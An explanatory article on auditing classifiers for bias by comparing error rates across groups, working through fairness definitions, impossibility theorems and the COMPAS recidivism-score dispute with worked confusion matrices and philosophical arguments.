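# Auditing Classifiers for Bias by Analysing Their Errors

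## Classifiers, errors and what a bias audit compares

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to a category. For example, it might label a loan applicant "likely to default" or "likely to repay", or a chest X-ray "abnormal" or "clear". Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use classifiers to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. All of these programs make mistakes. An error audit sorts a classifier's mistakes by the group of people they affected and checks whether some groups are affected by more mistakes, or worse ones, than others. Researchers often call this a disaggregated evaluation.

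A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail for a small group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a test on 100 people, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A classifier that is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10 has an overall accuracy of 90 percent, even though its accuracy for the smaller group is zero.

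### From a score to a right or wrong decision

Many classifiers work in two stages. The program first computes a score, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely some outcome is. It then flags every case whose score reaches a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that lowering the threshold misses fewer cases where the outcome occurs but wrongly flags more where it does not. A single score can therefore yield many classifiers, each with its own pattern of errors.

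To judge whether a decision is right or wrong, an auditor needs a label, which is the recorded answer for that case. A positive label means that the thing the classifier looks for is present, whether that is good or bad.

Suppose a clinic scores 2,000 patients for diabetes, flags some of them for follow-up, and then gives all 2,000 a laboratory test whatever their score. The laboratory result is the label. Half of the patients belong to group A and half to group B. Diabetes is more common in group A, where the base rate (the share of the group with a positive label) is 30 percent, against 20 percent in group B. Counting each combination of decision and label produces a confusion matrix:

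| | Group A, diabetic | Group A, healthy | Group B, diabetic | Group B, healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 200 | 800 |

The 50 and the 100 in the top row are false positives, healthy people the classifier flagged. The 100 and the 50 below are false negatives, diabetics it missed. The four rates that follow differ in their denominators.

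| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 250/1,000 = 25% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| False positive rate | healthy and flagged ÷ all healthy | 50/700 = 7.1% | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | diabetic and missed ÷ all diabetic | 100/300 = 33.3% | 50/200 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | healthy and flagged ÷ all flagged | 50/250 = 20% | 100/250 = 40% |

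The classifier flags the same share of each group and is right about 850 people in each, so accuracy is also equal at 85 percent. But a diabetic in group A is more likely to go undetected, and a healthy person in group B is more likely to have a needless follow-up. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count false positives. In group B, a healthy patient has a one in eight chance of being flagged (the false positive rate), and a flag has a two in five chance of being wrong (the false discovery rate).

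### Three standards of equality

Selection-rate parity, also known as demographic or statistical parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of every group. The clinic's classifier meets it. This is the easiest standard to check because it doesn't use labels. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates the largest gap between groups with the help of a pool of unlabelled cases. But without labels, the standard can't take mistakes into account. A perfect classifier would fail it, because it would flag 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of fairness measures, adds the opposite case, in which a firm passes even though it selects qualified people carefully in one group and picks at random in the other.

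Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the decision and A for the group. Hardt and colleagues define the standard as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The equation requires that people with the same true answer have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. A perfect classifier always meets this condition. The clinic's classifier fails it, because its false positive rate differs between groups by 5.4 percentage points and its false negative rate by 8.3. The same paper also defines a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies the equation only to y = 1 and so does not restrict false positives.

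Calibration concerns a classifier's scores. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) writes it as P(Y = 1 | A = a, R = r) = r for every group a and every score r. For example, 40% of the patients who score 0.4 should turn out to be diabetic in both group A and group B. The formula has no threshold, and a confusion matrix cannot show whether it holds because the matrix does not record the scores.

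The clinic's score could be perfectly calibrated and still leave all the error rates in the table unequal. Suppose flagged patients score 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, while the rest score about 0.13 in group A and 0.07 in group B. These scores match the proportions of patients with diabetes (200 of 250, 150 of 250, 100 of 750 and 50 of 750), and a single threshold of 0.5 separates flagged from unflagged patients in both groups. Calibration and equalized odds generally conflict when base rates differ, as the dispute over the COMPAS criminal risk score showed.

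### What "bias" can mean

Whether the clinic's classifier is biased depends on what "biased" means. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call the term "bias" overloaded in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Bandy (2021) avoids it where possible in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of published audits, because it means different things in statistics, psychology and machine learning.

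"Bias" can mean a statistical difference, where some rate is higher for one group than for another. The clinic's classifier is biased in this sense. The word can also mean a fault in the data or the model, such as wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or a formula that fits one group badly. Such a fault could have produced the table, but the calibrated version shows that the same results could occur without one. People also use "bias" to mean unfair treatment, and calling treatment unfair is a moral or legal judgement about who ought to bear which mistakes.

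Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Mitchell and colleagues imagine data that measure crime perfectly. These data would have no statistical bias, but their crime rates would still reflect social injustice, including decisions about what to define as a crime. Some of the technical literature doesn't distinguish between the two senses of bias. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, treat fairness as the absence of bias. This definition is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it assumes that an unbiased classifier is fair, which an audit has to argue for.

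### The steps of an error audit

An audit can cover more than errors. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of forensic DNA software, adopts a broad definition of an audit as an independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Barocas and colleagues do not call a comparison of error rates an audit, because audits in other industries also examine procedures and documents. *Access Denied* (2025), on auditors' access to data, describes computing parity measures as only the first and least invasive step of an assessment. That step has several parts, each of which rests on assumptions.

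**Choosing the groups.** An auditor can group people by social categories such as race and gender, or by observable properties such as skin tone and glasses. Combining attributes gives narrower subgroups, which can expose failures that single attributes hide. In the Gender Shades study, an audit of commercial programs that infer gender from photographs of faces, Face++ misclassified 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women, as Bandy recounts. The auditor assumes that the chosen categories match the groups that are harmed and that the records place people in them correctly. Records often don't include race, so auditors infer it from proxies, variables that stand in for it, such as surname and postcode. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examined this practice in insurance pricing with data from North Carolina. Wrong guesses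 mixed the groups together, which shrank the measured differences between them, and were more common in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others.

**Obtaining labels.** Comparing error rates across groups requires labels that are equally accurate for every group and available for all the relevant cases. Few audits have a laboratory test for everyone, as the clinic did. Mitchell and colleagues point out that credit records count only loans repaid through formal banks, and so understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed informally. This is called label bias. They also note the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Sometimes the label is another person's opinion. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a company's audit of its own software for prior authorization,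 the approval that a US health insurer gives before a treatment. The auditors counted an error wherever the software disagreed with the human reviewers. This measures agreement with the reviewers, so any prejudice the software shared with them would count as accuracy.

**Fixing the threshold.** Error rates depend on both the score and the threshold, so the auditor must use the threshold that applies in practice. Hutchinson and Mitchell warn that developers sometimes train a model to be fair at a default threshold such as 0.5, although a different threshold can change the result considerably. The auditor also assumes that the program's flag determines the decision. Where a caseworker or doctor can overrule the program, the errors that affect people come from the program and the human together, and Barocas and colleagues observe that testing the program alone may reveal little about these combined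 errors.

The rate that deserves most attention depends on which mistake does the most harm. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, gives priority to missed cases when hospitals predict readmission within 30 days, and to calibration within each group when intensive-care staff predict deaths. It reports several measures side by side because a single fairness score would have hidden the conflict between them. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates the danger of merging errors with a hypothetical triage system that is 85 percent accurate for each of three groups. In one group, all the mistakes are routine cases ranked as urgent, and in another they are all emergencies ranked as routine. Comparing even a well-chosen rate assumes that a given mistake harms everyone equally. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this, because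 being refused a loan for education may do a different amount of harm from being refused a similar sum for a holiday home, though both count as the same error.

**Testing the differences.** Some gaps between groups arise by chance from sampling. In the clinic, the gap of 8.3 points in false negative rates has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 16.4 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the gap remains very uncertain. With a tenth as many patients and the same rates, the interval would run from about −17 to +34 points, and auditors could not tell which group fared worse. The precision of the estimate depends on how many diabetics each group contains, because the false negative rate is calculated only from diabetics.

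Auditors handle small groups in different ways. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) drops any group with fewer than 25 labelled test cases, which avoids wild estimates but leaves the smallest groups unexamined. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) keeps them, applying standard large-sample tests to big groups and a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values, to small ones. Failure to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists, unless the audit was large enough to find one. To address this, Anterior's auditors declared in advance that they would tolerate differences of up to 5 percentage points, a limit that rests on a judgement about acceptable harm and cannot be derived from statistics. They then checked that their intervals were narrow compared with that band, and by this test found no meaningful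 disparity by sex, age or socioeconomic status.

A real gap in error rates between groups may have little to do with the attribute that defines them. Barocas and colleagues cite a US National Institute of Standards and Technology test of face-recognition programs, which failed more often to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The institute cautioned that the groups may have differed in how much time had passed between the photographs. A better design can rule out some rival explanations. Researchers who found that speech-recognition programs misheard Black speakers more often had Black and white speakers read the same words. They could then be fairly sure that the fault lay in how the programs modelled sound rather than vocabulary.

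Without such a design, the cause cannot be determined from the numbers alone. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics on labels, scores and groups while differing in how the data arose and in what a fair response would be. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed that even the best predictor possible with the available information will in general perform differently across groups, because groups differ in how many of their members are easy or hard to classify. The calibrated version of the clinic's score could be such a predictor. If the clinic knows nothing more about its patients, no better score exists and the gaps remain.

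Their partial remedy is to reweight the whole population so that its recorded characteristics resemble those of one group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the actual group. If the gap vanishes, the mix of characteristics accounts for it. In US census survey data, this mix explained much more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious weakness, because a model that fits the data badly can pass the same check. They therefore advise auditors to state their causal assumptions openly, including any about how people came to be in the data.

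### What the surveys cover, and an older tradition

The survey literature covers finding and removing disparities much more than explaining errors. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 papers from the standpoint of software engineering. It defines a "fairness bug" as an imperfection that makes a system depart from a required fairness condition, and fairness testing as any activity that reveals such bugs by running the code. Neither definition covers why the bug arose. Hort and colleagues collected 341 publications on repair. Of these, 123 alter the training data, 212 alter the training process and 56 adjust the finished model, with some doing more than one. A developer who does not know where a disparity comes from has little basis for choosing among these approaches.

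Reviews of published audits show a similar gap. Bandy classified 62 audits of public systems by their main concern. Distortion of media, such as partisan search results, accounted for 29 and discrimination for 21. Only seven dealt with misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications, and none of these examined the harm to particular groups. An audit that looks for bias in a classifier's errors falls between the discrimination and misjudgement categories. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the review to 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024, and found that distortion had made up more than two-thirds of the work in every year since 2018. Only 46 of the audits examined any group attribute. Of the 38 that considered gender, 32 treated it as binary.

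Educational testers had worked on the same problems half a century earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers asked whether admission and hiring tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. The test may have favoured them, or the grades, which served as labels, may have been the more biased measure.

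Critics objected that Cleary's definition overlooked differences in false positive and false negative rates between groups with unequal base rates. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick set out the equivalent of equalized odds, 40 years before Hardt and colleagues did. Work on such definitions then largely stopped. The criteria conflicted, and nobody could show which one should prevail. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no statistic that could unambiguously identify an unfair test question.

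Test designers kept one diagnostic tool from the period, differential item functioning. It compares how people of equal ability from different groups do on a single question. If their chances of answering correctly differ, the designers examine the question for a cause and may remove it. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no equivalent in machine learning when they wrote, so they outlined one. It would check whether borrowers with the same predicted chance of repaying differ by group in income or any other input.

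## Unequal error rates in the COMPAS criminal risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that scores people accused of crimes on how likely they are to offend again. Courts in many parts of the United States use it to help decide whom to release before trial, and some also use it for sentencing and parole. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The program uses criminal records and a questionnaire, which has no question about race.

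In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly marked them as likely reoffenders far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the same data showed the score worked equally well for both races. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure bias, and researchers soon proved that no realistic score could satisfy both sides' measures.

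### The Broward County audit

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. It then searched court records up to April 2016, matching people to their records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

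The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide, which says the score predicts a new offence within that time.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag. After dropping people with less than two years of records, it was left with 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

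| | Black, new arrest | Black, no new arrest | White, new arrest | White, no new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (5–10) | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged (1–4) | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

The false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. Overall accuracy barely reflects these differences. Calculated from the same counts, it was 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

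Some critics thought the cut-off was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants both fell, but the rate for Black defendants was about three times as high (16 percent against 5 percent). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

Differences in age and criminal history explain part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7. In a similar analysis, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who matched them on such factors and on whether they later reoffended.

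A result like this depends on how the analyst models the other factors, so it may not mean that the formula uses race indirectly. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to infer parts of the formula and found that the score does not change linearly with age. Once the estimated effect of age is removed, the score does not necessarily depend on race. The paper also found signs that officials often miscompute COMPAS scores, which comparing group error rates would not reveal.

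### Northpointe's reply

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias. The company based its case on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. In ProPublica's own table, the PPV is 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones, so flagged defendants in the two groups were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of flagged people reoffended in both groups, but stood by its finding that the mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants.

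Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data, tested the scores' calibration and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so calibration here means only that defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova confirmed that this was approximately true for Black and white defendants.

A given COMPAS score did not indicate the same risk for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that women who scored 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 percent of the time. Women who scored 7 were about as risky as men who scored 5. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. By the standard Northpointe itself invoked, the version the county used therefore overstated women's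 risk.

### Why both findings can hold at once

Chouldechova showed that a single equation ties the two sides' figures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, the share who will reoffend. The classifier correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags (1 − p) × N × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The PPV fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

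[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any classifier that correctly flags at least one person. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The first two rows below use the actual figures. The last two assume a PPV of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both groups, close to the values for all defendants combined.

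| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, actual | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 45% |
| White, actual | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23% |
| Black, equalised | 1.059 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 43% |
| White, equalised | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 26% |

Even if flags were equally reliable for both races and the classifier missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the gap would still be 16.5 percentage points, down from 21.4. This remaining gap comes entirely from the first column.

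A developer who wants to close the gap has to let something else differ. One option is to keep the PPVs equal and miss more Black reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false positive rate would mean missing about 70 percent of them instead of 28 percent. Another option is to let the PPVs differ, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, about 70 percent of flagged Black defendants would be reoffenders, compared with 59 percent of flagged white defendants, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each race. Chouldechova thinks this second approach may be preferable in some cases.

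### The general theorem

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.3 means a 30 percent risk in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in each group.
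- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in each group.

For scores, the two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of positive cases in it, so the group's average score is p. Let x be the average score of its negative cases and y the average score of its positive cases. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or

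x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction is then perfect, with every positive case scoring 1 and every negative case scoring 0.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risks by intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect.

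The theorem doesn't rule out improving on all three conditions at once. Suppose a score is calibrated, and positive cases average 0.6 in both groups. With the Broward base rates, negative cases would average 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants, a gap of 0.16. If better information raised the average for positive cases to 0.9 in both groups, the averages for negative cases would fall to 0.11 and 0.06, and the gap to 0.04. The score would still be calibrated, and defendants in both groups who don't reoffend would be better off. A developer whose score has unequal error rates therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that the gap is as small as possible.

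Another way to avoid the conflict between calibration and equalized odds is to relax one of them. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, a weaker condition than calibration. Spanning keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

### One threshold, two distributions of risk

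The equations show that the gap must exist but give little sense of why. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain it by looking at how risk is spread within each group. Imagine a program that knows everyone's exact risk of reoffending, and a court that detains anyone whose risk is 50 percent or more. On their analysis that threshold would be right if preventing a crime were worth twice the cost of detaining a person. Two groups of 1,000 people might look like this:

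| Risk of reoffending | Group 1 | Group 2 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 | 500 | release |
| 30% | 300 | 300 | release |
| 60% | 300 | 150 | detain |
| 90% | 200 | 50 | detain |

Every score is accurate, the court applies the same standard to everyone, and the groups differ only in how many of their members fall at each level of risk. In group 1, 530 people would not reoffend if released, and the court detains 140 of them (120 with a 60 percent risk and 20 with a 90 percent risk), a false positive rate of 26 percent. In group 2, it detains 65 of 725 such people, or 9 percent. The false negative rate is 23 percent in group 1 and 51 percent in group 2, and the PPVs are 72 and 67.5 percent.

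Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold for detention, and discrimination in the usual legal and economic sense means applying a lower threshold to one group than to another. Error rates, however, average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. A group's false positive rate might be high because the group faces a stricter standard or because more of its members have a high risk, and the rate alone cannot show which.

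A program can have a higher false positive rate for one group even when it predicts reoffending equally well for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward data and measured how often it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. A perfect model would do so every time, and a coin toss half the time. Theirs did so 76 percent of the time for Black defendants and 75 percent for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the model ranked Black defendants correctly only 57 percent of the time, and those it still flagged had been flagged by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

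Equalising the rates with separate thresholds has drawbacks too. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold is a risk of 25 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) estimate that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates in Broward County uses thresholds of 17 and 31 percent. The lower one has to apply to white defendants, since they have the lower base rate. (The 2018 text swaps the two figures, but it also says that white defendants would face an overly strict standard.) The court would then jail some white defendants it would otherwise release. It would also release some higher-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often come from their own communities. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that satisfying common fairness standards in Broward County could greatly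 reduce public safety. The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that policies built to satisfy such standards are typically worse than some available alternative on every goal at stake.

These calculations assume that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. They also don't show that calibration is a good test of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. A calibrated score can therefore discriminate by leaving out information, and neither Northpointe's PPVs nor the calibration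 test would have detected this kind of discrimination.

### From unequal error rates to unfairness

ProPublica moved directly from unequal error rates to bias. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

1. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black people than of white people.
2. A flag makes a person worse off, because a judge who sees it is more likely to keep that person in jail.
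3. People who will not reoffend are alike in the respect that matters, so a fair procedure gives them all the same chance of a wrongful flag.
4. Nothing else about the case justifies the difference.

It follows that COMPAS is unfair to Black defendants.

The Broward figures support the first premise, as long as rearrest is a good enough measure of reoffending. Whether flags do harm depends on how courts use them. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the racial gap in average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag added ten months, Black defendants in this group would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases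 a wrongful flag may benefit the person flagged.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether innocent people in different groups should have an equal chance of being wrongly flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the appeal of this demand by pointing out that when innocent people in one group get higher scores than innocent people in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores.

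Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a qualified version of the demand for equal error rates. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Acting on a prediction requires weighing the risk of jailing someone needlessly against the risk of releasing someone who will offend. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS made 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among Black defendants, and 76 for every 100 among white defendants. The system seems to have been weighted toward caution for Black defendants and toward leniency for white defendants.

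However, this ratio can mislead in the same way as the error rates. In the example with two groups and a single threshold, group 1 had 127 false positives per 100 false negatives and group 2 had only 46, although the court weighed the two mistakes identically for everyone. Hellman allows for this by treating an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. Hellman adds that making predictions more accurate for everyone would reduce the problem, and that US discrimination law lets designers use race to improve accuracy more freely than many assume.

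Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects the demand for equal false positive rates. Long argues that a decision procedure is fair if its thresholds give proper weight to the interests of everyone it puts at risk of a mistake. The worse it is to detain someone needlessly, the higher the threshold should be. A higher threshold for Black defendants may therefore be justified if detention does more harm to them and their communities, which Long thinks there are many reasons to believe. This argument depends on the harm a mistake does, not on base rates. Equalising false positive rates, by contrast, requires a lower threshold for whichever group would otherwise have the lower false positive rate, whatever its members' interests. If a government used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, Long points out, equalising false positive rates would make it harder for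 Black people to get the money.

Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 80 percent of those Bs are correct. But 10 percent of the students who deserved an A in section 1 wrongly got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section, because the teacher applied one standard and would have read his paper the same way in either section.

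The example matches Chouldechova's equation exactly, because the PPV is 80 percent and the false negative rate is 20 percent in both sections. But a calibrated score with one threshold does not always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate, as Long claims it must. In the calibrated version of the diabetes clinic's score, group A had the higher base rate but the lower false positive rate. Which group has the higher false positive rate depends on the whole distribution of risk in each group, and the base rate is only the average of that distribution.

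Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the argument without relying on base rates. In the example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
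| Coins predicted heads | 12 labelled 0.75 (9 land heads) | 10 labelled 0.6 (6 land heads) |
| Coins predicted tails | 8 labelled 0.125 (1 lands heads) | 10 labelled 0.4 (4 land heads) |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| PPV | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The base rates are equal, but the error rates and the PPVs all differ because room A has clearer cases. Hedden argues that the algorithm is still perfectly fair, because it ignores which room a person is in, relies on the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Equal error rates therefore can't be a necessary condition of fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the example rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions. It also clarifies the exception for equal base rates in Kleinberg and colleagues'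 theorem. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the three conditions together, but they don't ensure that the most informative score will do so.

Hedden concedes that rooms differ from races, because nobody has been oppressed over their room and the room doesn't influence the coin. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, such as a formula's reliance on a proxy for race. When a fair algorithm has unjust effects, Hedden suggests that the remedy may be to change the surrounding conditions or how people act on its predictions.

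*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, which replies that coins are the wrong model. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a program like COMPAS predicts what a defendant will do from the records of other people who resemble them. The paper argues that this difference is morally important, so a criterion that is unnecessary for fair predictions about coins may still be necessary for fair predictions about people. The reply also raises a difficulty for Long's example, because the teacher at least read Filbert's own paper, whereas a defendant whom COMPAS flags may be in jail because of what similar people did. But an objection to judging people by what others did applies to every statistical risk score, including one with equal error rates, so it takes a further argument to show that equal rates are the right remedy.

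Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If that is right, Northpointe's defence needs an argument that calibration matters for fairness, just as ProPublica's accusation needs one for equal error rates.

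Hellman and Hedden agree that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on the distribution of risk in each group, which ProPublica's confusion matrices do not show.

### Errors in the data and the meaning of an arrest

ProPublica's data, which researchers have reused many times, contain mistakes. *Technical Response to Northpointe*, by ProPublica, acknowledges that time periods overlapped for 4 of 10,985 defendants in an analysis of violent reoffending, which made no difference to the results. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake in the two-year datasets. ProPublica meant to keep only people with two years of records, but it applied this rule properly only to non-reoffenders. The datasets therefore contain too many reoffenders, which makes the base rates of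 reoffending too high.

This mistake distorts Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's. Extra reoffenders don't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and they barely change the false negative rate if their scores were like those of other reoffenders. The PPV is calculated from both groups, so the extra reoffenders raise it and make flags look more reliable than they were. Anyone who puts the Broward figures into Chouldechova's equation is therefore using inflated values for p and PPV, although their effects cancel out in the false positive rate.

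The data record arrests, but the court wants to know about crimes. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders of one race more often, every measure in the dispute could be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A score calibrated to arrests would then overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime, which weakens the case for COMPAS. The effect on the error rates is harder to predict, because it depends on how COMPAS scored the offenders police failed to catch. The same problem arises wherever labels misstate the outcome, as they did for a hospital risk score that used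 cost as a proxy for illness.

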